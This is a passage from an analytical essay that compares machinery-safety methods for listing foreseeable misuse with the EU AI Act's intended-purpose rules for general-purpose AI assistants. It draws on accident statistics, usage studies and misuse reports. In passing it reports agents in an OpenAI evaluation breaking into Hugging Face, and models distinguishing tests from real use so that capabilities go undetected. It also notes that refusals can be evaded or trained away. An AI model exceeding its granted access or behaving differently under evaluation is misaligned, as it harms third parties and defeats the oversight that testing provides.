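The test also leaves out some serious harms, such as those caused when a chat assistant gives one patient a dangerous schedule for coming off a medicine. A much weaker model could have made the same mistake, so the risk is hard to call specific to advanced capabilities. If the assistant's intended purpose is not high-risk either, neither Article 9 nor Article 55 clearly covers the case.

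The two sets of duties also start at different times. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lawmakers' reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI had come out, according to European Parliament Research.

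Most systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply will stay exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption helps the maker of a stable product more than the provider of an assistant, who may replace the underlying model several times a year.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) addresses the intended purpose of general-purpose systems whose provider presents them as broadly applicable across many contexts and functions. If the provider does not consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, and the system as high-risk. This applies particularly where the high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

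A disclaimer alone does not keep an assistant out of the high-risk category. Suppose a provider's terms of service forbid hiring decisions, but its website shows a manager using the assistant to shortlist applicants. Under the draft, the assistant is high-risk because its overall presentation promotes a use that the terms exclude. To avoid that classification, the provider has to describe the limits clearly, concretely and consistently in its contracts, usage policy, advertising and technical documentation. It has to do the same for exam scoring, credit scoring and the other listed uses.

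In paragraph 10 of the draft, the Commission says that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. An employer who ranks applicants with an assistant marketed for everything is therefore, oddly, using it as intended. A provider that specifies less about how its product should be used can call less of its customers' behaviour misuse. Similarly, a platform maker that gives no maximum slope has less basis for calling it misuse when a crew parks on a hill.

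Smith (2026) writes in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that the passage changes what some people had assumed about general-purpose assistants. The passage is not binding, however, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. According to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), it had been due by 2 February, and the public consultation was open until 23 June. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version.

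### Objections to paragraph 12

One objection is that the provider does not choose the purpose. As the law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out the reasoning, the user decides what to do with a multi-purpose system, so the user defines its intended purpose and may take on the provider's obligations if the use is high-risk. This accurately describes how people use chat assistants, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the use intended by the provider. The Act deals with users separately in Article 25, under which someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties for it.

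A subtler version of the argument is that failing to prevent a use is different from designing a system for it. *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, an article by the MLex journalist Luca Bertuzzi in CEE Legal Matters, quotes Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance, who thinks providers could argue this. Bertuzzi, writing before the draft, concluded that without guidance the argument could succeed or fail. Under the draft it mostly fails, because a provider that markets a system for every use and excludes none has expressed an intention broad enough to cover hiring.

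The large model providers object that paragraph 12 would make almost every general-purpose model high-risk, because people can use such a model for anything, as abeldantas reports in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. The blogger, who sits on the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum for a Portuguese technology cooperative, replies that classification under paragraph 12 depends on how the provider presents and restricts the system, not on ability alone. Providers can limit the uses, since they already train their models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. They can also comply with the high-risk rules, for the whole system or for the parts that need it.

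The reply is right about the text, but the comparison with bombs is weaker. People sometimes get round refusals, and job applications are also harder to police than bomb recipes, which a provider can usually recognise from the subject of the request. A request to compare two job applications could come from a recruiter, a careers adviser or an applicant's sister, and only the recruiter's use is high-risk. A provider can refuse all three, which makes the product worse, or help all three and rely on its terms. The industry therefore has a fair complaint about enforcement, which differs from the complaint it has been making.

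Exclusions also move duties to people who may not know they have them. Bertuzzi imagines that Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, and an employee does it anyway. The employer might then become the provider of a high-risk system without its managers noticing. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb". Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

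The European Union's Digital Omnibus has since specified what the original provider must give such a company: technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one. The employer in Bertuzzi's example would have a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. That may deter companies that know about the rule from ignoring exclusions, but it also makes a proper assessment less likely for an applicant whom the system has wrongly rejected.

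### Four substitutes for an intended use

If nobody can list the uses, a provider can still set limits on something else. The table compares four candidates.

| Substitute | What it bounds | What it leaves open | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions in a usage policy | The purposes that the provider permits | What people do anyway | A licence can repeat the exclusions, but the provider cannot see breaches |
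| Capability | What anyone can achieve with the model | Abilities that tests miss, and harmful uses of ordinary abilities | Other people can train the model further |
| Access and tools | What the system can reach, and how much it can do there | Harm that comes from the answers themselves | Whoever runs the model chooses its tools |
| User population | Who can give the system tasks | Shared or stolen accounts, and harm to people who never use the system | Anyone with suitable hardware can use it |

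**Usage policies** are the closest equivalent to the machine maker's manual, and the only one of the four that deals directly with purposes. Bertuzzi reports that some advanced customers already look at these policies when negotiating licences, and he expects providers to start competing on what their policies allow.

However, an AI provider can avoid the duty to assess foreseeable misuse by excluding uses, whereas a machine maker cannot. The platform maker who rules out hoisting must still assess it if builders will predictably do it. When an AI provider effectively rules out every high-risk use, its system is no longer high-risk, so Article 9 and its duty to evaluate foreseeable misuse do not apply. The provider of a frontier model still has duties under Article 55, but those concern systemic risks, and an employer wrongly rejecting one applicant hardly counts as one. A provider that wants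 to follow the machinery method should therefore use its policy to sort uses into intended use and misuse, and then assess both.

**Capability** limits what the model can do, regardless of who is asking or why. If tests show that a model cannot find serious flaws in software, the provider has some grounds for treating attacks that require this skill as beyond the model's abilities. The EU used capability this way in its ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. A system's capabilities can bring it under the ban if its safeguards are inadequate, even if the provider shows that it intended something else.

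A load limit can prevent a builder from lifting 300 kilograms on a platform designed for 200 without interfering with the platform's intended use. Capability limits are harder to set for an AI model because a provider can rarely remove a dangerous ability and keep the useful one intact. For example, the skill that lets a model find flaws in a bank's software is equally useful to the bank's engineers and to a criminal. Many harmful uses also require no unusual ability, since a fraudster may only need fluent, polite letters in forty languages.

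**Access and tools** allow limits most like those on a machine, because a provider or deployer can use numbers to set them. An assistant that handles a company's purchases can have a spending limit of 500 euros a day, permission to read the supplier list but not to change it, and no way to contact anyone outside the company. Engineers can test these limits, and setting them does not require guessing the user's purpose. But they can fail, as OpenAI found when agents in its own evaluation broke into Hugging Face. They also do not prevent harm from a person acting on the assistant's text, such as a patient following a bad medication schedule.

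Limits have to account for the whole arrangement of agents as well as each agent in it. An agent with no access to payments may be able to ask a second agent that has it to make a payment. When classifying systems, the Commission's draft similarly treats linked agents as a single system if they serve a high-risk purpose together.

**User population** corresponds to the machine maker's decision about who will operate the machine. A provider can restrict its most powerful hacking tools to security firms whose identity it has checked, and assess those tools for trained users. For an assistant open to the public, it has to assume, as a maker of consumer machinery does, that users have no special training. An age limit in the terms does little to narrow the user population if children can easily sign up.

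Restricting users protects fewer people than it appears to, because an AI assistant can harm people who have never used it, such as a rejected applicant, the target of a fraud or the person in a faked photograph. In machinery safety, everyone in the danger zone is an exposed person, and the danger zone of a system with internet access has no obvious boundary.

None of the four fully replaces an intended use, but a provider can combine them into something an assessor can work with. It can set limits for each configuration it offers rather than for the model as a whole. Configurations might include a public chat service that returns only text, a programming agent confined to an isolated workspace, and a security tool for vetted firms. This resembles the requirement in the machinery guide that the intended use cover each operating mode. Bertuzzi applies similar reasoning to a hypothetical case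 in which OpenAI forbids CV screening with ChatGPT except for a few valuable clients. He suggests that those clients' version has a different intended purpose, so one could treat it as a different system and leave the other customers' version out of the high-risk category.

The limits of each configuration need to be specific enough that someone can notice when they no longer hold. If a deployer connects the chat service to an email account, or the provider switches to a stronger model, the old assessment no longer applies to the product.

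### When the weights are public

A provider that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these limits. People can run their own copies without the provider's filters, account checks or records of use. The provider controls what the model can do at release but not afterwards, because others can train it further to add a skill or remove its tendency to refuse.

The assessment therefore has to come before release and cover the widest limits: any user, any tool and an indefinite lifetime. A model does not wear out as a machine does. A copy from 2026 will work just as well in 2036, on cheaper hardware and perhaps with tools that nobody has invented yet.

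It is less clear how much later tampering the provider has to foresee. The EU's ban on abusive images covers output that people can obtain "without requiring significant technical modification". A user who finds a clever prompt has not modified the model, while one who retrains it on a large collection of illegal images has probably modified it significantly. The wording of the ban does not settle the case of a user who removes the refusals with a short, cheap round of extra training, or downloads a copy from somebody who has already done so.

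Under the recitals to the Digital Omnibus, corrective measures should be reasonable for the system in question, taking into account whether it was released as open source. A provider that cannot recall copies of its model may therefore have to do less after a misuse is discovered. But publishing the weights should not excuse the provider from foreseeing that misuse, since it knew before the release that it could not correct the copies.

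## How machine designers list misuses in advance

After setting a machine's limits, a designer has to list its reasonably foreseeable misuses, specifying who does what, when, and how it injures someone. To identify these misuses before anyone is hurt, designers draw on what they already know about the machine, the work and human behaviour.

### What the designer starts from

Under ISO's October 2025 draft, the designer gathers four kinds of information: a description of the machine, including documents on earlier designs; the laws and standards that apply; experience of use, meaning accidents, near misses, malfunctions and illnesses linked to this machine or similar ones; and facts about the operators, such as their size and the postures the work requires. ISO also recommends exchanging information with future users where practicable.

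The designer then lists the tasks people perform in each phase of the machine's life. The draft names 15 tasks as a minimum: setting, testing, programming, changing the process or tool, starting, feeding, removing the product, stopping, stopping in an emergency, clearing a jam, restarting after an unscheduled stop, fault-finding, cleaning, preventive maintenance and corrective maintenance. Only starting, feeding, removing the product and stopping belong to an ordinary production run. In most of the others, someone is preparing the machine or fixing a problem, often with their hands close to parts that can move.

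During any task, the machine either works as intended or malfunctions. The causes of malfunction in the draft include odd-sized workpieces, power failures, damaged floors, software errors and AI whose behaviour has changed in use.

Annex B of the standard adds tables of examples. One sorts hazards into ten groups, such as mechanical, electrical and noise hazards, with a column of origins and a column of possible consequences. The designer combines entries from the two columns to get descriptions such as "crushing due to moving elements". The last group covers combinations of hazards, such as repetitive work, heavy effort and a hot room, which can together cause heat stroke. Further tables list tasks that can expose people to hazards, and events that can lead to harm, such as an unexpected start-up.

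ISO wants designers to record every hazard, even one already controlled by a measure against another hazard. Suppose a solid guard keeps hands away from a blade and also muffles its noise. If nobody has recorded the noise as a hazard, a later designer may replace the guard with a light beam. The blade would stop when a hand broke the beam, but workers would be exposed to noise that could damage their hearing.

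### Seven predictable behaviours

The draft also gives examples of how people predictably behave around machines. For each behavior, the table gives a simple case and the year the behavior was added to the list.

| Behaviour | Plain example | Listed since |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of the machine | A hand-held saw kicks back and the user cannot hold it | 2003 |
| Reflex when something goes wrong | A board slips and the worker grabs for it, towards the blade | 1991 |
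| Lack of concentration, stress or carelessness | A tired operator presses the wrong button | Carelessness 1991, lack of concentration 2003, stress 2025 draft |
| Taking the path of least resistance | A worker climbs over a conveyor instead of walking round it | 1991 |
| Pressure to keep the machine running | A packer pulls out a crushed carton while the belt is moving | 2003 |
| Behaviour of certain people, such as children or disabled people | A child reaches into a garden shredder | 1991 |
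| Untrained people disabling a safety function by accident | A new cleaner knocks a sensor out of line, so it no longer detects people | 2025 draft |

The list began with four behaviours in a 1991 European standard, which ISO republished as a technical report the following year. That version covered normal carelessness but explicitly excluded deliberate misuse. ISO (2003) dropped this exclusion from the list and added behaviour caused by pressure to keep the machine running. A packer who reaches onto a moving belt usually knows that the instructions forbid it, so the list now included people who knowingly break rules to get their work done. The 2025 draft covers deliberately defeating a guard separately, under risk estimation.

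The table includes unintended actions, such as losing one's grip on a saw, as well as misuse, so ISO's heading also covers "unintended behaviour of the operator". The distinction makes little difference to the designer, because the saw can cause the same injury whether or not the operator acted intentionally.

Designers can also see the causes of some of these behaviours in a machine's drawings. In its 2016 report on ergonomics, ISO treats discomfort and fatigue as warning signals because they can lead to accidents. If loading a machine means leaning sideways all day, the designer can predict lapses of concentration without knowing anything about the operator's character.

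### A grid for a work platform

A designer can combine these lists in a grid, which makes it harder to skip a combination. The ISO draft requires designers to consider tasks, machine states and behaviours, but it does not prescribe a grid or any other method and refers to a companion report for examples.

One example is a mobile elevating work platform with a boom, a basket for two people and stabilisers, the legs that fold out to widen its base. A grid with the 15 tasks down the side and the seven behaviours across the top has 105 cells. For each cell, the designer considers how that behaviour could turn that task into a hazardous situation. Doing this once for a platform that works properly and once for one that is malfunctioning gives 210 prompts. At five minutes each, they take 17.5 hours, or a little over two working days.

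The designer has to reinterpret some rows to fit the machine. For a work platform, "feeding" means getting people and tools into the basket, and "removing the product" means getting them out. If programming doesn't apply, the designer crosses out that row and records why.

One cell combines **setting** with the **path of least resistance**, on a platform in working order. For example, a crew with a single lamp to change leaves the stabilisers folded in because folding them out would take longer than the job.

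The tipping calculation used earlier for the load limit shows what this does. Suppose the earlier figures, under which the platform tipped at any load above 400 kilograms, hold with the stabilisers out, and that leaving them in moves the tipping line half a metre inwards. The platform's 2,000 kilograms then act only 0.3 metres inside that line, and the basket hangs 4.5 metres outside it, so the platform tips when

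load × 4.5 m > 2,000 kg × 0.3 m,

which means at any load above about 133 kilograms. Two workers of 75 kilograms each are enough. The hazardous situation is two people in a raised basket above a base too narrow to support them, and the hazardous event is the loss of stability.

The answer in the same cell changes when something is wrong. ISO counts poor surroundings, such as a damaged floor, among the causes of malfunction. Here the crew folds out the stabilisers but does not bother to fetch the plates that spread the load, and one leg sinks into soft soil. Heavy Equipment Guide's *New IPAF global safety campaign targets MEWP overturn incidents* (2025) reports that the International Powered Access Federation (IPAF), the trade body for this equipment, made stable ground the theme of its 2025 safety campaign. MEWP stands for mobile elevating work platform.

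A second cell combines **stopping in an emergency** with **reflex**, again on a working platform. An operator raises the basket while looking at the job instead of the steel beam overhead, and the beam pins the operator against the control panel. The lever moves the basket only while someone holds it, so letting go should stop it. But the startled operator may grip harder, or the beam may press the operator's chest onto the lever, and then the basket keeps rising. The hazardous situation is a person between a rising platform and a fixed structure. Kozlowski (2024), in *This Year's IPAF Safety Campain Focused on Crushing*, reports IPAF's count of 118 deaths from such entrapments over a decade.

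The designer might add a frame above the basket to keep heads clear of beams, but the frame can itself catch on a beam. ISO requires designers to check whether each new measure creates new hazards and to add those to the list, so the list can grow while the design gets safer.

The third cell combines **restarting after an unscheduled stop**, **pressure to keep the machine running** and a malfunction. The controls in the basket fail halfway through a job that is already late. The platform has a second set of controls at ground level. IPAF's *The Principles of MEWP Recovery and Rescue* (2024) includes ground control operation in its guidance on recovering a platform, but the crew uses these controls to carry on working. One worker stays in the basket and shouts directions to a colleague below. The hazardous situation is that the colleague is moving a person near a live overhead power line without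 being able to judge the distance. If the basket touches the line, current can also pass through anyone on the ground who is touching the machine, including a rescuer at the controls, so the designer adds another entry.

### Why designers can finish the list

The 210 prompts produce far fewer than 210 entries because many of them lead to the same hazardous situation. For example, a careless crew, an inexperienced crew and a crew with only one lamp to change may all leave the stabilisers retracted.

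The platform can also injure people in only a limited number of ways, nearly all of which require somebody to be in it, under it or next to it. KHL's *IPAF accident statistics 2013 published* (2014) lists 53 deaths worldwide in 2013, 46 of them from four causes: overturning (16), falls from height (13), entrapment (10) and electrocution (7). ForConstructionPros' *Electricity #1 Cause of Safety Incidents With Powered Access Equipment in 2025* ranks electrocution as the leading cause of fatal and serious incidents in 2025, followed by falls from the platform and overturns. For 2024, ForConstructionPros reports overturns first, then entrapment and falls. The order changes from year to year, but a designer working from the 2013 figures would have listed the leading causes for both years.

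The list of tasks is short for a similar reason. A work platform does one job, and next year's version will need much the same setting up, loading and repair as this year's. A designer can therefore learn a good deal about how people will misuse the new machine by watching them use the old one.

Type-C standards, each of which covers one kind of machine, give the benefit of this experience to makers who have not had the accidents themselves. Such a standard sets out the machine's limits, its significant hazards (those that need specific action), the measures against them and ways to verify those measures. According to Annex C of ISO's draft, one can assume that a team of experts familiar with the machine assessed its risks to produce the standard.

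The draft recommends that the designer find a suitable type-C standard, compare its scope with the limits of the machine, and check that it covers every significant hazard before applying its measures. Any hazard outside the standard needs its own full assessment, and the manufacturer must still assess the machine even when following the standard.

Committees also revise these standards as uses change. A draft amendment to *Safety of woodworking machines*, on hand-fed surface planers, adds hardened plastics with physical properties similar to wood and explicitly adds foreseeable misuse to the scope. Under the older text, a manufacturer who sold a planer for plastics would have had to work out for itself how the different material changes the hazards.

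### What the method misses

The grid covers only the tasks that someone has listed. The gap is obvious for a work platform, because the draft's 15 tasks include neither driving the machine nor working at height, which is the machine's purpose. ISO calls the 15 a minimum, and a table in Annex B mentions driving and the rescue of trapped people, but a designer in a hurry could fill in all 105 cells without considering either.

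Driving would have been worth including as a row. The European Commission's machinery guide calls for particular attention to machines whose operating position can turn relative to the rest of the machine, because turning it can reverse the direction of some movements. If a platform's boom has swung round to the back, an operator who pushes the lever forward may drive in a direction they are not looking. Adding driving, working at height and rescue to the tasks brings the total to 18 × 7 × 2 = 252 prompts.

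Designers can also miss rows when they overlook some of the machine's likely buyers. Tree work accounted for 13 percent of the incidents reported to IPAF for 2025, according to ForConstructionPros. A designer who considered only building sites may not list the task of sawing through a heavy overhead branch from the basket.

This kind of grid also considers one task and one behaviour at a time, but an accident may happen only when two people make different mistakes on a windy day. Among more formal methods, FMEA starts from failing parts, HAZOP from deviations from normal operation, and STPA from flaws in control. ISO also tells the designer to identify hazards that involve no task, such as lightning or a bursting hose.

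Accident history can fill some of these gaps, but only where people have had accidents and reported them. ISO warns against inferring a low risk from an empty accident record. This warning was in a note in the 2010 edition, and the 2025 draft moves it into the main text.

A simple calculation shows why the warning matters. Suppose a maker has 300 platforms in use, each with a 1 in 200 chance of a fatal accident in any year. The probability of a year without a death is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22 percent. A first year without a death would therefore not be surprising, even though a fleet of 10,000 such platforms would have about 50 fatal accidents a year.

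Reporting is also patchy. IPAF's accident programme began as a voluntary one. *Electrocution tops IPAF fatality data* (2026) records 76 deaths in 2025 from reports in only 25 countries, and 71 percent of the electrocution reports came from the United States. American power lines may partly explain that share, but so may American reporting habits. According to KHL's *Latest IPAF Global Safety Report released* (2021), IPAF also called in its report for more data on near misses, which are harder to collect because no one is hurt. A crew that changes a lamp safely without extending the stabilisers has no near miss to report, and will probably do the same next time.

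## Whether a list of misuses can cover open-ended uses

A work platform does one job, so its designer can go through every pairing of task and behaviour in about two working days. A chat assistant has far more tasks. In January 2026, Anthropic reported over 3,000 distinct work tasks on Claude.ai, the website for its chat assistant. Combining 3,000 tasks with the same seven behaviours, once for a working model and once for a malfunctioning one, gives 42,000 prompts. At five minutes each, they would take 3,500 hours, or about two years of one person's work.

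A large company could do that much work. But the 3,000 tasks leave out what people do outside their jobs, and drafting a contract counts as one task whether the model can only return text or can also send the contract to the other side. If the provider distinguished ten sets of tools and five groups of users for each task, the two years of work would become a hundred.

### The case against listing uses

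Even a provider that finished such a grid would soon have to revisit it, because new models bring new uses. After OpenAI released an image model in April 2026, the share of ChatGPT messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8 percent, according to *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone who had listed ChatGPT's misuses in March would have had to review every entry involving images, such as forged receipts.

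Providers test models for new abilities before release but can miss them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) points out that such tests cover only "issues we think to look for". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

Adversaries make any gap in the list more dangerous. A fraudster who keeps rewording a request until it succeeds is in effect searching for a gap, whereas a packer who reaches onto a moving belt is not looking for a hazard the designer forgot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation schemes. OpenAI says that organised criminal groups rarely keep to one type of scam, so a provider that blocks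 one type may only move them to another.

Finally, last year's use is a poorer guide for a chat assistant than for a work platform, because the assistant can become a partly different product within a year. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) says that most use a year earlier was conversation. Sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks that Claude carries out as an agent, and chat transcripts no longer fully capture what people do with it.

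### Starting from harms instead

The best response to open-ended uses is to list types of harm instead. People can use a model in countless ways but can harm each other in far fewer, just as a few causes account for most deaths on work platforms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) sorts its cases into seven areas of harm. Bengio and colleagues group malicious use under only four headings: criminal activity with AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.

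An assessor can begin with an outcome, such as a pensioner losing his savings, and work backwards. Either the pensioner sent the money himself, because someone won his trust or frightened him, or someone else got into his account. To win his trust, a fraudster has to find him, start a conversation, keep it going for weeks and arrange a payment. A model could help with each step, for example by sorting lists of names, answering messages in his language at any hour, or writing false investment statements. The Cambodian group's four schemes share most of these steps, so one analysis can cover all four and probably new schemes too.

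Reports of actual misuse give this reply a good deal of support. OpenAI (2025) said in October that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of users since February 2024, and that attackers mostly "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and compared their behaviour with known attacker tactics. The accounts had used AI across the full range of those tactics, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The most common use, found in 67.3 percent of the accounts, was offensive tooling such as malware.

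Even a novel scheme may contain little that is new at this level. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes what appeared to be a new tactic in an influence operation. Its members invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer to keep criticising the United States. Few people would have listed that tactic in advance, but the entry "fake people try to sway public opinion" would have covered the outcome and most of the method.

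However, a list of harms is short partly because its entries are abstract. A platform designer who reads "overturning" knows to look at the stabilisers, but "fraud" does not suggest any particular design change to an AI engineer. The engineer has to break fraud down into individual steps, which can also have innocent uses. For example, a message asking after somebody's health may be a step in a romance scam or ordinary kindness. An engineer who works backwards from harms can therefore identify what to prevent, but often not which requests the model should refuse.

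Lists of harms also come from past cases, and new kinds of harm appear. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists Anthropic's seven areas of misuse. A list from ten years ago could have included six of them: fraud, hacking, surveillance, covert influence campaigns, conventional weapons and the misuse of biology. It would probably not have included illicit distillation, which means training one model on another's answers without permission.

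Sometimes a familiar harm comes about in a new way. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents that broke in were taking part in OpenAI's own evaluation. Any list of misuses would have included a break-in at a technology company, but an assessor working backwards from this one would have looked for a criminal behind it.

The match between the 832 accounts and known tactics is also less reassuring than it looks, because analysts who sort behaviour into an existing catalogue tend to find a place for it. Anthropic itself concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, and that shared frameworks will have to evolve as fast as the attacks.

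Starting from harms makes the task manageable and covers many schemes that nobody has imagined, but it still misses some. Machine makers judge how much they have missed partly from accident history, so the question is whether AI providers can use their own records in the same way.

### What usage studies record

Providers have one advantage over machine makers. A company that runs a chat assistant can keep a record of conversations, including those that ended without harm, while no one records every use of a work platform.

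The best-known study of such records is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI's economists and outside academics. OpenAI now regularly publishes similar figures under the name Signals, and its *Download data and methodology* explains the sampling. Anthropic (2026) published a study of Claude usage in March. For a separate study also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories.

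| Study | Sample | Categories | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | 1.58 million messages, up to July 2025 | 24 topics | Business accounts, under-18s, people who had not logged in |
| OpenAI, Signals | 1.8 million conversations, July 2024 to December 2025 | The same topics, plus work activities | Business accounts, under-18s, deleted chats, banned or deactivated accounts, users who opted out of model training |
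| Anthropic, March report | 1 million conversations, 5 to 12 February 2026 | Tasks from a US government list of occupations | The rest of the year, and uses that resemble no job |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people, December 2022 to February 2026 | OpenAI's 24 topics, plus topics that software found in the data | Anyone unwilling to share their history |

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the first sample as 1.5 million conversations, but *What ChatGPT Users Want* puts it more precisely at 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. OpenAI has continued Signals since the edition in the table. *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, runs to September 2026 and still leaves out organisations' accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

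Chatterji and colleagues found that three topics (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) made up nearly 80 percent of conversations. Use outside work grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent. These figures help set a product's limits because they show that a provider cannot assess an assistant mainly as an office tool.

Studies that sort conversations into fixed categories are much less useful for finding misuses. As Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note, the category "practical guidance" does not distinguish a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. When they used software to group conversations without preset topics, they found health questions in India and Brazil, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. They warn that categories built for a global product will capture the uses their designers anticipated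 more readily than others. A study that relies only on fixed categories can therefore miss unanticipated uses, as can the list of misuses it might help to check.

Tamkin and colleagues built Clio, Anthropic's analysis system, so that analysts need not know in advance what to look for. Clio uses a model to summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries and describes each group. This can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to produce search-engine spam.

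To protect privacy, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example threshold. With that threshold, a misuse that occurred 49 times in a sample of a million conversations would disappear from the results. At the same rate, it would occur about 49,000 times a day among a billion daily conversations. The ChatGPT study's queries similarly returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

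The most serious gap in the Signals sample is that it excludes banned accounts. When OpenAI bans someone for fraud, that person's messages drop out, and a careful fraudster may already have kept theirs out by deleting the chats or opting out of training. These exclusions are reasonable in data meant for economists, but they remove many of the users whom a misuse assessor most needs to study.

### What misuse reports and incident databases add

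Providers' misuse reports cover some of those users. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, published in September 2026, presents case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It lists detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as the sources of leads. The cases are not a random sample, so they show how people misuse Claude but not how often.

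The reports show gaps in detection. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian group after a lead from WhatsApp. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that misuse seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. One provider may see a request to translate a friendly message, another may see a request for a website, and neither may see the fraud.

The Next Web reports that only one of Anthropic's cases, which concerned distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. This may be because those models have better safeguards, had fewer users or had been on the market for less time, or because their misusers were harder to catch. The case studies do not show which of these explanations is right.

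The counts can't be added together across reports either, because OpenAI's 40 refers to networks and Anthropic's 832 to individual accounts. Bengio and colleagues judge that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these uses are remains limited.

Public incident databases come closer to the accident records that machine makers use. In the best known, the AI Incident Database, people submit published reports, mostly news stories, and editors group those about the same event. It had passed a thousand incidents by 2025. The victims of an overturned platform know what hurt them, but a pensioner who has lost his savings may never learn that a model wrote the fraudulent letters, so his case may enter the record as an ordinary fraud or not at all.

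A catalogue can list risks before they cause any incidents. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) compiled one from the research literature in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, with entries ranging from training data to the effects of AI on society. They expect a checklist to greatly reduce the chance that an assessor overlooks a risk, but say that theirs is not exhaustive. They also mention AVID, an open database to which people can submit risks, and the AI Risk Repository, whose first version gathered 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications. A catalogue with 777 entries is not necessarily more complete than one with eight, because it may divide the same risks into narrower entries.

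### What a million clean conversations prove

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a provider draws a million conversations at random, checks each one perfectly, and finds no case of a particular fraud. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of finding none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*). This probability falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. The provider can therefore be 95 percent confident that

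*p* ≤ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a sample of a million conversations contains no frauds, the limit is three frauds per million. At a billion conversations a day, that still allows up to 3,000 frauds daily. A billion conversations a day is realistic, since United Nations University puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at over 2.5 billion messages a day, and OpenAI counted more than a billion users in August 2026.

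To bring the limit down to one fraud a day, the provider would have to check three billion conversations and find no fraud. Tamkin and colleagues give a price of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations for a Clio run, so the check would cost about $1.5 million. Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than money. A filter that wrongly flagged one innocent conversation in 10,000 would raise 300,000 false alarms, which someone would have to sort through.

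Missed frauds weaken the limit itself. The 3,000 becomes 6,000 if the check catches only half of the frauds, and 30,000 if fraudsters disguise their requests so well that the check catches only one in ten.

The rule also assumes that conversations are independent, but misuse clusters by person. If someone searched the 202,590 conversations in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data for a fraud and found none, the rule would give a limit of about 15 per million conversations. Counting the 1,252 users instead would give a limit of 3/1,252, or about one user in 417. Even that limit would hold only for people like the participants, who were not a random sample and had agreed to show researchers everything they had typed.

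### The chance that the next case is new

The rule of three concerns a misuse that somebody has thought to look for. Another method estimates how much is missing from the list. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the war. If *N* is the number of cases so far and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once, then

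probability that the next case is of a new kind ≈ *N*₁/*N*.

In an invented example, a provider has 2,000 cases of misuse and has sorted them into 140 kinds, 60 of which contain a single case. The estimate is 60/2,000, or 3 percent, so about 30 of the next 1,000 cases would be of kinds not yet on the list.

One can see why this works by removing one case at a time and checking whether the other 1,999 include another of its kind. For 60 of the 2,000 cases they do not, so each of those 60 would have been the first of its kind if it had come last.

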